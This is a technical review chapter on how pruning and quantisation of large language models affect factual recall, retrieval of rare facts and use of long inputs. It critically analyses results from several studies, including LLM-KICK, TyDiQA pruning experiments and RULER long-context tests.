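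Two features of the design probably exaggerate the contrast. First, on tasks with only two labels, guessing gets half the answers right. A model that falls from 80 to 76 per cent on such a task stays within the 5 per cent limit but loses 4 of its 30 points above chance. Second, forgetting a fact may help when the passage contradicts it, because the stored answer no longer competes with the passage. Pruning raised OPT-30B's accuracy on these questions by as much as 9.7 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pruning can make a model's answers depend more on the prompt. Neither feature affects the comparison between closed-book and open-book questions, which is the best evidence that models lose facts first.

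Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Compressing LLMs* with Vicuna, a family of chat models built on LLaMA. Their collection of tests, LLM-KICK, also allowed a 5 per cent loss. On trivia questions without supporting documents, pruned models stayed within that limit up to 20 or 25 per cent sparsity and failed once sparsity reached 30 to 35 per cent. When given relevant documents, Vicuna-7B stayed within the limit up to about 40 per cent sparsity and Vicuna-13B up to about 50 per cent. Models pruned in 2:4 and similar patterns failed both with and without documents.

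Jaiswal and colleagues found that accuracy fell less abruptly on MMLU than on the trivia questions. They attributed this to the model only having to choose an option on MMLU, instead of producing the exact answer. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore understate how many facts a model can no longer supply without being shown options.

The effect of pruning on instruction following is less clear. Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruned models did as well as the original on MT-Bench, the set of two-part questions from the previous section, only up to about 25 per cent sparsity. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites later work in which pruning reduced stored knowledge but sometimes improved instruction following. The two findings may be compatible, since many MT-Bench questions require knowledge as well as instruction following.

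### Is pruning the cause, or size?

Smaller unpruned models show the same pattern. Meta trained each size of its OPT model separately, on the same amount of text. Jin and colleagues found that going from the 30-billion-weight model to the 13-billion-weight one was enough to lower closed-book accuracy by more than 5 per cent. On open-book questions, even the 6.7-billion-weight model stayed within 5 per cent of the largest.

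Pruned models may lose facts because they have fewer weights, rather than because pruning does some particular damage. Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more weights to store more unrelated facts, whereas a small set of weights can handle many different prompts. A result from LLM-KICK fits this explanation. Removing 46 per cent of Vicuna-13B's weights leaves it with as many as Vicuna-7B. Pruned that far, it scored 46.3 per cent on MMLU with SparseGPT and 45.3 per cent with Wanda, close to the unpruned Vicuna-7B's 46.7 per cent. Magnitude pruning scored only 31.7 per cent, so the pruning method matters too.

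The comparison does not prove that small and pruned models get facts wrong for the same reason. A small model may never have learned a fact that a pruned model learned before pruning. A wrong answer also does not show that pruning erased the fact. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* that compression mostly displaces knowledge within the model.

The loss of factual recall also depended on which layers were pruned. Jin and colleagues separately pruned the attention layers and the feed-forward layers of LLaMA-13B. Removing 60 per cent of the feed-forward weights reduced closed-book accuracy by 14 per cent more than removing 60 per cent of the attention weights. The feed-forward layers are about twice as large, so pruning them by the same percentage removed more weights. But size alone cannot explain the result, because pruning either kind of layer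 did about equal harm on the linear-rule task. The experiment supports earlier research that located factual recall mainly in the feed-forward layers.

### Factual recall after quantisation

The results for pruning may not carry over to quantisation, which removes no weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested quantisation on three models from 2024. They asked the models 9,696 short questions about 26 kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

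| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 63.0 | 73.1 | 77.0 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 63.2 | 73.0 | 71.4 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 60.7 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 60.6 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 60.1 | 25.2 | – |

Two of these figures are doubtful. The paper's list of models includes a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3 8B but no 8-bit one, so the 71.4 per cent in the 8-bit row probably belongs to the 4-bit model. The 25.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B is unlikely to reflect a loss of knowledge, because the same compressed model did almost as well as the original on the paper's other test. A fault in the compressed file would have affected both tests, so the figure more likely comes from how this test was run.

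Excluding those two figures, 8-bit models lost less than one percentage point. At 4 bits, the Qwen models lost about 3 points and Llama 3 8B lost between 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues conclude that quantisation does not harm recall enough to make it a bad way to compress a model. Their 8-bit results are more reassuring than those in LLM-KICK, where 8-bit Vicuna lost 8 to 10 per cent of its accuracy on trivia questions.

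Wang and colleagues also conclude that smaller models of the same family lose more, but their figures barely support this. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.5 points and Qwen2.5-14B lost 2.8. With AWQ, the 7B model lost 2.7 points and the 14B model lost 2.5.

The losses varied by kind of fact. Every version of Qwen2.5-7B named all the countries' capitals correctly. At 4 bits, accuracy fell from 39 per cent to between 32 and 34 on people's mothers, and from 49 to between 39 and 46 on chief executives. A few scores rose. With AWQ, for example, accuracy on countries' currencies went from 93 to 97 per cent. We would expect both losses and gains if rounding mainly changes answers the model was already unsure of, as it does with flips.

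#### Where in the network the loss appears

To locate the loss, Wang and colleagues scored individual neurons, which here means entries in the long intermediate list of numbers in a feed-forward network, by how much each raised the log-probability of the correct answer. They used the lowest score among the original model's top 300 neurons as a threshold and counted how many neurons in the compressed model exceeded it. The compressed model had fewer neurons above the threshold than the original, and the largest reductions were in the last layers.

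They also added up the contributions within each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the totals fell most in the final two layers. In Llama 3 8B, the totals fell in the middle and later layers but rose in the last ones, so the paper's general claim that quantisation mainly affects the last layers fits Qwen better than Llama.

This analysis shows where the correct answer loses support, but not why. The researchers chose four kinds of fact on which accuracy had fallen, so some neurons were bound to contribute less to the correct answer. A stronger test would restore the last layers to 16 bits and check whether accuracy on those facts recovered.

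#### Questions that need two facts

The paper's other test requires the model to combine facts without writing out the steps. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it must identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name, Lula. The researchers also asked the model for each fact separately. They measured how strongly the numbers at each layer inside the model pointed to Stevie Wonder, and how closely its predictions for the combined question matched those for the simple question about his mother.

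Quantisation usually harmed the first step more than the second. With AWQ, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the first fact fell from 35.2 to 24.7 per cent, and on the second from 40.5 to 35.6. Its accuracy on the combined question fell less, from 24.7 to 21.8. Most other Qwen versions changed little, and 4-bit GPTQ raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the second fact from 40.5 to 45.2. The internal measurements varied by layer, model and method, with no consistent pattern.

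The largest gains are the least credible. Llama 3 8B answered 4.5 per cent of the combined questions correctly before compression, 20.9 per cent with GPTQ and 19.6 per cent with AWQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise can sometimes help recall, but it is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold improvement. The GPTQ and AWQ versions were ready-made files from a third party, while the two bitsandbytes versions scored about 3 per cent. A difference in the files or in how the software handled the prompts is a simpler explanation.

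### Separate curves for memory and reasoning

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, fitted one for each of three abilities. Memorising covers closed-book questions such as those in TriviaQA. Applying knowledge covers MMLU, HellaSwag and two similar tests. Reasoning includes GSM8K and the harder ARC science questions. They quantised Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, with GPTQ and used this formula:

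−ln(accuracy) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

N is the number of weights outside the model's token tables, B the number of bits, C the number of passages of calibration text and G the number of weights that share a rounding step. Accuracy is adjusted for guessing, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. The left side falls as accuracy rises, so increasing a variable improves accuracy if its exponent is negative and reduces accuracy if its exponent is positive.

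| Ability | A | α (size) | β (bits) | γ (calibration text) | δ (group size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 2,080 | −0.315 | −0.964 | −0.040 | 0.064 |
| Applying | 7,370 | −0.409 | −0.982 | −0.023 | 0.069 |
| Reasoning | 12,700 | −0.405 | −1.356 | −0.034 | 0.087 |

Of the three abilities, reasoning is the most sensitive to the number of bits and to group size. Applying knowledge is the most sensitive to model size, though only slightly more than reasoning is. Memorising is the most sensitive to the amount of calibration text.

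Qwen3-8B has 6.95 billion weights outside its token tables, so A × N^α is 1.65 for memorising. When the model is quantised to 3 bits with 128 calibration passages and a group size of 128, the other three factors are 0.641 for the bits, 0.925 for the calibration text and 1.364 for the group size. The product of all four is about 1.34, and e^−1.34 gives an accuracy of 26 per cent. At 4 bits the same calculation gives 34 per cent.

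Going from 4 bits to 3, the model therefore loses 24 per cent of its accuracy on memorised facts. Its predicted accuracy on reasoning falls from 48 to 37 per cent, also a 24 per cent loss, and on applying knowledge from 62 to 55 per cent, an 11 per cent loss. Reasoning has the largest exponent for bits, but the formula does not predict that this model loses a larger share of its accuracy on reasoning than on memorised facts.

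Calibration text has little effect. Increasing the number of passages from 8 to 1,024 raises predicted accuracy on memorised facts at 3 bits from 25.1 to 26.8 per cent. The three exponents for calibration text are too uncertain to rank. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3 models, reasoning had the largest calibration exponent. Reasoning was again the most sensitive to bits, but only slightly more than memorising (−1.645 against −1.596).

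The formula is unreliable outside the range where most of the data lie, and only five of the 165 configurations behind it used 8 bits. For Qwen3-8B it predicts that accuracy on memorised facts rises from 34 per cent at 4 bits to 49 per cent at 8, a bigger gain than from 3 bits to 4. But Zhou and colleagues themselves found that average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests levelled off above 3 bits, and in the experiments on Qwen2.5 the difference between 4 and 8 bits was only about 3 points. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the formula's predictions were least accurate for memorising, with an average error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for applying and 5.6 for reasoning.

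The formula does not hold at 2 bits, and Zhou and colleagues analysed those models separately. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights failed at everything. Those with about 4 billion or more kept some memory if the groups were small and there was plenty of calibration text, but their reasoning failed at every setting. These larger models therefore lost reasoning before they lost facts.

These results do not contradict the pruning experiments, because the two compare different things. None of the three groups of tests measures whether a model can find an answer in a given passage. The memorising tests require the model to produce an answer, while most of the others are multiple choice, so some of the differences between the curves may come from the format. All of the tests require short answers, not long texts such as biographies.

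### Do rare facts go first?

If a compressed model behaves like a smaller one, it should lose obscure facts first. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with model size. It also cites a classification of the ways models lose rare knowledge, which includes compression.

In the broadest test, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 quantisation and pruning methods to three models of 8 or 9 billion weights. It tested them on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, which it divided into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Before compression, the models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on the best-known subjects than on the others, and they generally remained more accurate on those subjects afterwards.

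The researchers then calculated what share of its original accuracy each group kept. If accuracy falls from 50 to 40 per cent on well-known subjects and from 15 to 13 per cent on obscure ones, the well-known group has lost more points but kept a smaller share of its accuracy, 80 per cent compared with 87. In 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, the obscure group kept a larger share than the well-known group. The differences were small for the usual 4-bit methods, with every group within 5.3 percentage points of the overall share. With pruning in patterns such as 2:4, the obscure group was 23 to 40 points above the overall share.

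On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, the obscure group did better than the well-known one in only 82 of the 105 combinations. The near-perfect result may therefore be partly due to PopQA itself. Its scoring accepts any answer that contains the right word, and a model can sometimes guess a person's occupation or country without knowing anything about the person. If guesses make up a larger share of the correct answers about obscure subjects, and compressed models still guess as before, accuracy on those subjects will appear to hold up well. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

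Two other studies found that compression did harm rare facts more than common ones, but both compressed an unusual part of the model, a large lookup table of stored entries that some recent models have alongside their ordinary weights. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model that read only a 1-bit version of its table. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.2 points for the quarter of questions with the most obscure subjects and by 1.5 points for the quarter with the best-known. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), a Qwen model with a compressed table was also less likely to make new mistakes about popular subjects than about less popular ones.

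The evidence suggests that models with ordinary quantised or pruned weights do not lose rare facts first, although it comes mainly from one study of three fairly small models. The kinds of fact that Qwen2.5-7B lost most readily were often ones it had handled poorly before compression, but those facts were not necessarily rare, because a model can also have low confidence in well-known facts.

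## Are the missing facts erased or only harder to produce?

When moderate compression makes a model answer wrongly, the right answer is often still among the few that the model ranks as most likely. When common methods quantise a model to 2 bits, the right answer usually doesn't emerge anywhere in the network. The best evidence comes from quantised models. The most detailed experiment on pruned models gave them a passage to read, so it shows less about stored facts.

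### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

In 2023, Hoang and colleagues suggested that compression may either erase knowledge or leave it in the weights but stop the model from retrieving it. They tried to decide between these explanations by repairing a compressed LLaMA-7B in two ways. The first added a small number of trained weights, which they took as a way of restoring lost knowledge. The second left the weights unchanged and placed a trained prompt, made of artificial tokens, before each question. They argued that if the prompt was enough to repair the model, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

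On TriviaQA, prompts restored more accuracy than extra weights after quantisation, but less after pruning. With GPTQ at 3 bits, accuracy rose from 33.0 per cent to 34.9 with extra weights and 36.4 with prompts. With half the weights pruned by SparseGPT, it rose from 28.9 per cent to 33.3 with extra weights and 30.9 with prompts. Neither repair cleanly tests a single explanation, because extra weights can redirect a model as well as teach it, and a trained prompt can carry information of its own.

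Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used a more direct test, asking a model the same questions before and after pruning. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test after pruning | If the answer is gone | If it is only harder to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scoring | The model does little better than guessing | The model still picks the right option |
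| Rank of the right token | Far down the list | Just below the top |
| Several sampled answers | The right one rarely appears | The right one often appears |

### The same questions in three formats

Wen and colleagues used Wanda to set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero. They took 200 questions in each of nine languages from the multilingual dataset TyDiQA and put the source passage in every prompt. They tested several languages because pruning harms some more than others, and this gave them many failures to study. The accuracy of written answers fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

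The model answered each question in three formats. In the first, open generation, it wrote a short answer without seeing any options. In the second, the prompt listed the right answer and three wrong ones, and the model still had to write its answer. The third was multiple-choice scoring of the same four options.

Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that the original model had answered correctly both in open generation and by multiple choice. After pruning, the model could answer some of these questions only by multiple choice. The share was 39 per cent in Swahili, 35 per cent in Arabic, 34 per cent in Russian and 12 per cent in English. The pruned model got few questions wrong in both formats.

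In English, the model lost at least 12 per cent of these answers, yet its accuracy hardly fell. If both figures cover the same questions, pruning must also have corrected other answers, as happens with flips.

Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The first token of the right answer had become the pruned model's third choice, and the model still picked the right option in multiple-choice scoring. Its written answer was vaguer but not false, since 1427 is in the 15th century. It counted as a failure because the scoring of written answers checks for the reference answer in the model's text. Some of the other failures may be of this kind.

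A model can pick an answer from a list even when it no longer writes that answer, because the two formats compare it with different alternatives. Suppose the original model gives "1427" a probability of 0.30, "the 15th century" 0.25 and three wrong dates 0.02 each. Pruning changes the first two to 0.22 and 0.28, so the written answer becomes "the 15th century". If the only options are 1427 and the three wrong dates, the model still picks 1427, which remains far more probable than the others.

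*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models with whole layers removed. Removing eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct left its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU almost unchanged, at 62.0 per cent compared with 62.1 before. On NQ-Open, where the model has to write the answer from memory, accuracy fell from 27.9 to 20.9 per cent. The two tests use different questions, so this comparison cannot track individual facts. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, He and colleagues found that the option letters were mostly not among the model's most probable tokens. Pruning changed the letters' probabilities less than those of the most probable tokens, and often left the same letter ahead.

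### How close is the right answer?

For the questions that the pruned Qwen3-8B could answer only by multiple choice, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median was 17. This comparison is more informative than comparing 3.5 with the whole vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, because grammar and the passage rule out most of those tokens. The first token is only a rough guide, since right and wrong answers can begin with the same one.

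In open generation, the model always took the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Wen and colleagues tested beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, and sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. For each of 100 questions per language, they generated five answers by beam search and ten by sampling, and checked whether any was right. The table shows the pruned model's results in three languages.

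| Language | Greedy answer right | Right answer among five from beam search | Right answer among ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 28% | 49% | 60% |
| Arabic | 36% | 49% | 57% |
| Swahili | 39% | 55% | 74% |

Across all nine languages, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent. The share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in ten samples barely changed, from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent.

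The second pair of figures understates the damage, because a right answer can become much less likely on each attempt and still turn up at least once in ten. If the chance of being right on one attempt falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the chance of being right at least once in ten attempts falls only from 99.9 to 89 per cent. A user who sees ten answers also has to work out which one is right.

Most of the pruned model's failures also could not be recovered. Of the 560 questions it got wrong with greedy decoding, beam search recovered 20 per cent and ten samples recovered 30 per cent, whereas sampling recovered about 20 per cent of the original model's failures. This difference supports the idea that pruning adds questions the model nearly gets right to those it already could not answer.

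Adding one worked example to the prompt helped more. It narrowed the accuracy gap between the original and pruned models from 12.5 to 1.0 percentage points in Arabic, from 23.5 to 5.5 in Swahili and from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the example may also show the model what form of answer to give. A model that has just seen a short, exact answer may write "1427" instead of "the 15th century".

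### Do the controls rule out other explanations?

To test whether the wrong options were too easy to reject, Wen and colleagues replaced them with the three answers to other questions that looked most like the right one, judged by shared runs of letters. Pruning then lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 85.0 to 82.1 per cent, compared with 90.0 to 86.8 per cent with the usual options. The share of questions that became answerable only by multiple choice hardly changed, at 26.5 per cent with the new options and 27.2 per cent with the usual ones.

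Even with this control, a model could find the right option by matching words, without being able to work out the answer itself. The wrong options are answers to other questions, so the right one is probably often the only option that appears in the passage.

Wen and colleagues ran a second control to test whether a list of options helps just by showing what an answer looks like. Accuracy in written answers was 46.9 per cent with no options, 42.2 with only the three wrong ones, 32.1 with four unrelated ones and 75.8 when the list included the right answer, so options helped only when the right answer was among them. But 46.9 per cent is also the original model's accuracy with greedy decoding, so they seem to have run this control on the unpruned model. If so, the control shows how options help in general, not what pruning does.

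The formats also start from different accuracies, so their raw losses are hard to compare. Wen and colleagues divided each loss by the accuracy that the format had to lose. By this measure, open generation lost 21 per cent, writing with options shown lost 10 per cent and multiple-choice scoring lost 5 per cent. The order is the same as for the raw losses.

The result also held for other models. Of the questions each model had answered in both formats before the same pruning, 39 per cent became answerable only by multiple choice for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 50 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Pruning with calibration text in several languages instead of English alone raised accuracy in both formats but left the gap between them at about 44 points.

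In other cases, the facts do seem to be erased. After adjustment, Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion weights lost at least as much accuracy in multiple choice as in open generation. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store information more redundantly, so more of it survives pruning. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is also small but showed a large gap between the two formats.

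The results for Bengali and Telugu are harder to interpret. Ten samples recovered only 12 per cent of the pruned model's failures in each language, compared with 59 per cent in Swahili. Yet Bengali had the highest share of questions that became answerable only by multiple choice, at 50 per cent. Sampling should have recovered more of these if they were all near misses, so the Bengali result suggests that picking the right option is weak evidence that a model came close to writing the answer itself.

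The largest limitation is that the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so these are mostly failures to extract and phrase it. They don't show whether pruning erases facts from the weights. Testing that requires questions without passages, such as those on which pruned models begin to fail at about 30 per cent sparsity.

### Weakened signals and broken computation

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, tested quantised models without giving them passages to read. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and three other models unfinished sentences, such as one naming a country and asking for its capital, and checked which token each model predicted next. They quantised the models mainly with GPTQ, and argue that quantisation can fail in two ways.

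In the first kind of failure, signal degradation, the model computes much as before but less precisely, so the right answer forms but the model then outputs a different one. In the second, computation collapse, parts of the network stop working and the right answer never forms. The 4-bit models showed signal degradation, and the 2-bit models showed computation collapse.

When the 4-bit Llama got a fact wrong, the right token was usually still among its five highest-ranked predictions. At 2 bits, the model's accuracy was zero. The right token's rank fell into the thousands, and the model produced common tokens such as "the" or a full stop instead.

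To see where the answer was lost, the researchers applied the model's final step to the numbers inside each layer, which shows how probable each token is at that point. In the 4-bit model, the right answer became more probable in the middle and later layers even when the final answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than in the original model. In the 2-bit model, the right answer's probability stayed near zero in every layer.

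Another test involved copying the original model's activations into the compressed model, one layer and token at a time. In the 4-bit model, copying them into the early layers at the last token of the subject's name made the right answer much more likely, so the later layers could still use the original activations. The same change had almost no effect in the 2-bit model.

Parts of the feed-forward network also behaved differently. Its layers contain gates, whose signs largely determine which entries in the intermediate list are active. At 2 bits, more than 30 per cent of the gates had the wrong sign, and the most active entries were mostly different from those in the original model. The layers' outputs pointed in directions almost unrelated to those of the original outputs. At 4 bits, the outputs still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 means the same direction.

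### Which repairs worked?

The researchers tried to repair the 4-bit models in two steps, without retraining. First, they stored the most sensitive weights at higher precision. These weights were in the first two layers of Llama and Mistral, which the researchers kept at 8 bits, but were scattered through the network in Qwen and Gemma. Second, they found the layer whose prediction had the highest confidence and amplified that prediction. The table covers only facts that the original model got right and the 4-bit model got wrong.

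| Model | Facts lost at 4 bits | Recovered by extra precision | Recovered by both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,116 of 7,777 | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 507 of 4,294 | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 497 of 4,055 | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 774 of 6,375 | 34% | 64% |

These recovery rates overstate how well the repairs work, for two reasons. The 4-bit models score zero on these facts by definition, so almost any change to the rounding would recover some. For example, AWQ at 4 bits got 28 per cent of Llama's lost facts right without any repair. The table also leaves out any facts that the repairs may have turned from right to wrong.

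The first step restores some of the precision that rounding removed, so it does not show that the 4-bit weights still held the answer either. The amplification step is better evidence because it uses only what the partly repaired model already computes. It made the largest difference in Qwen, where it doubled the share of recovered facts.

Giving sensitive weights extra precision did not repair the 2-bit Llama, and neither did adding small matrices to offset the rounding errors. Quantising just the first layer to 2 bits, with everything else at 16 bits, cut accuracy from 100 to 65 per cent on facts that the 4-bit model had kept. Accuracy was 42 per cent with the first two layers at 2 bits and 2.5 per cent with the first six. Keeping the early layers precise did not help either, because the signal broke down as soon as it entered the 2-bit layers.

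*ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar break in models trained with the rounding in place. Training changed the weights by 10 to 20 per cent at 3 and 4 bits, but by about 40 per cent at 2 bits and below. Liu and colleagues interpret the larger change as the model building new representations instead of correcting small errors.

Models quantised to 2 bits do not always collapse. Zhou and colleagues say that the two kinds of failure are not tied to particular bit widths. In *D²Quant* (2026), the same Llama model had a perplexity of 18.6 on Wikipedia text with GPTQ at 2 bits and 11.5 with a newer method, so even the GPTQ version could still predict text to some extent. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compared methods that round each weight separately with one that replaces groups of weights with entries from a shared list. At 2 bits, the methods that round separately scored about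 29 per cent, the level of guessing, while the shared-list method scored 63 to 66 per cent. Models quantised with the shared list kept about 90 per cent of their question-answering accuracy, but between 51 and 100 per cent of their accuracy on tasks that required writing.

A weakened signal can also seriously reduce accuracy. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B still showed this first kind of failure, but its MMLU score fell from 63 to 49 per cent. On GSM8K, which requires written working, its accuracy fell from 57 to 10 per cent.

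### Do the pruning and quantisation results agree?

The studies agree on moderate compression. The right token often ranked just below the top one, both in Qwen3-8B with half its weights removed and in Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that quantisation weakened the neurons supporting the right answer without silencing all of them, which is consistent with this.

The agreement is limited because the experiments measured different things. Zhou and colleagues did not test the same facts with multiple-choice questions, and Wen and colleagues did not examine the internal workings of the pruned model. The smaller Qwen models, which lost multiple-choice accuracy as well, may have suffered something like computation collapse or just lost information.

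Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, conclude the opposite, that quantisation removes knowledge. They rounded the activations of four small models to 4 bits and asked 2,000 questions without accompanying passages. With the best settings, each model lost 139 to 164 right answers and gained 44 to 58. They argue that the two numbers would be closer if rounding only added noise.

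When a model writes out its answers, noise alone could turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, because a wrong answer that changes will usually become another wrong one. Sathyanarayanan and Xu scored only written answers, so they could not distinguish an answer that had dropped to second place from one that had vanished.

Their results do show that some facts are much more fragile than others. The models lost 43 to 51 per cent of the answers that none of the other three models knew, but usually 6 to 9 per cent of the answers that all three knew. The difference remained among answers that a model had held with similar confidence. This conflicts with the PopQA results in the previous section, where models retained obscure facts at least as well as famous ones. The two studies defined obscurity differently, and one mainly compressed weights while the other compressed activations.

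*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for uncompressed models that could help to settle the question. It counts a fact as stored if a model can supply it when given the text that leads up to it in Wikipedia, then tests whether the model can answer ordinary questions about the same fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. Models therefore often fail to produce facts they have stored, even without compression. Running both tests on a model before and after pruning would show how many of its lost answers it could no longer supply even when given the Wikipedia text.

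## How well does a compressed model use a long input?

In most tests, 8-bit quantisation has done little harm to a model's use of long inputs. 4-bit models still find nearly every fact planted in an 8,000-token text, but in a 128,000-token text they often miss many more than the original model does. The size of the loss depends on the model, the quantisation method and the test. There is less evidence on pruning. Removing individual weights from one model did no more damage to its predictions in long texts than in short ones, while removing whole parts of another left it mostly unable to find a fact in a text of a few hundred tokens.

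### Planted facts and whole novels

A long-input test must require the model to read the text instead of answering from memory. Researchers usually plant a made-up fact, called the needle, in a long, unrelated text and ask the model for it. The needle links a key to a value, such as a name to a number, and the question supplies the key. Because the value is arbitrary, the model cannot have learned it in training. Researchers can also lengthen the text without changing the question.

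Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, ran two tests of this kind at 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. RULER has three tasks in English: finding one value among several similar needles, copying a random 32-character string exactly, and listing several values that belong to the same key. ONERULER covers 26 languages. Half of its questions have one needle, and the other half have only four misleading needles, so the right answer is that the text does not contain the value.

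A third test, NoCha, requires more than finding a sentence. The model reads a book of up to 128,000 tokens, usually a novel, and judges two claims about it, one true and one false, that differ in a small detail. It earns credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The test has 723 pairs.

The researchers ran these tests and two writing tasks, about 9,700 items in all, on five models from 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. Each original had five quantised versions: FP8 (8-bit weights and activations), GPTQ with 8-bit weights, and AWQ, GPTQ and NF4 with 4-bit weights.

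### Losses at each length

Averaged over all tasks and models, the two 8-bit methods lost 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points, though the paper is inconsistent about which lost more. At 4 bits, the average loss was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4.

These averages include tasks on which quantisation did almost no harm. The effect of length is clearest on RULER, where Mekala and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers. Their fit gives the following estimated accuracies, in per cent, for a typical language model and task.

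| Version | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 | 78 | 60 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 99.2 | 78 | 59 |
| FP8 | 98.4 | 77 | 55 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.1 | 77 | 52 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 98.3 | 72 | 46 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 99.2 | 64 | 32 |

The raw averages are slightly less extreme, and their largest fall is 23 points at 128,000 tokens. At that length, the losses were too large to put down to chance for all three 4-bit methods, but not for either 8-bit method.

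Losses varied widely between models. Over the two longer lengths, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.2 points with 4-bit GPTQ and Qwen2.5 72B lost 10.3. With NF4, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30.7 points, Qwen2.5 7B lost 29.7 and Qwen2.5 32B lost 15.7. Larger models generally lost less than smaller ones in the same family, but Qwen2.5 72B's result with GPTQ shows that a large model can still lose a lot.

The good 8-bit results also took some care. With the default settings, 8-bit GPTQ noticeably damaged Llama 3.1 70B, and restoring its accuracy required adding SmoothQuant, which scales down outlier activations. Even with SmoothQuant, the model lost 11.1 points on NoCha.

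The NoCha results are otherwise hard to interpret. The original models averaged about 30 per cent, so their scores could fall only a little before reaching the level of guessing, and no method's overall loss was statistically significant. On books of more than 75,000 tokens, a few compressed versions lost 12 to 14 points, while others gained up to 3.

### A 59-point loss in one model

The largest loss in the study was on ONERULER. With NF4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points over the two longer input lengths (66 in an appendix), while Qwen2.5 72B, which is nearly the same size, gained 0.6.

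Length alone cannot explain the collapse, because the same version of Llama 3.1 70B lost no more than about 10 points on RULER at the same lengths. Excessive caution cannot explain it either, because a model that always answered that the value was missing would get half the questions right, and a model that had lost 59 points could get at most 41 per cent right. The model must therefore have given many wrong answers of other kinds. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse pattern. It lost 30.7 points on RULER with NF4 but did better on ONERULER with NF4 than with any other method. The researchers do not explain these differences.

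The collapse also affects Mekala and colleagues' conclusion that quantisation does more harm outside English, by up to five times. In English, the three 4-bit methods lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points on ONERULER. In other languages with plenty of text online, GPTQ lost 3.8 points and NF4 lost 14. In languages with less text online, such as Swahili and Tamil, AWQ lost 4.7 and NF4 lost 8.4.

The large gap between languages comes mainly from Llama 3.1 70B with NF4. Its 59-point loss alone lowers the average over the five models by about 12 points. The published figures imply that the other four models lost an average of only about one point each with NF4. The statistical tests also support this explanation, since GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits reduced the odds of a right answer by roughly the same factor in English as in other languages.

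### Why Red Hat found almost no loss

Red Hat, a software company, reached a much more favourable conclusion. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on RULER at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, using 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), 8-bit integers or 4-bit weights. Up to 64,000 tokens, the quantised models kept over 99 per cent of the original models' scores. At 128,000 tokens, the 8-bit versions still did, but the 4-bit version of the 8B model kept only 85 per cent and that of the 70B model only 88 per cent.

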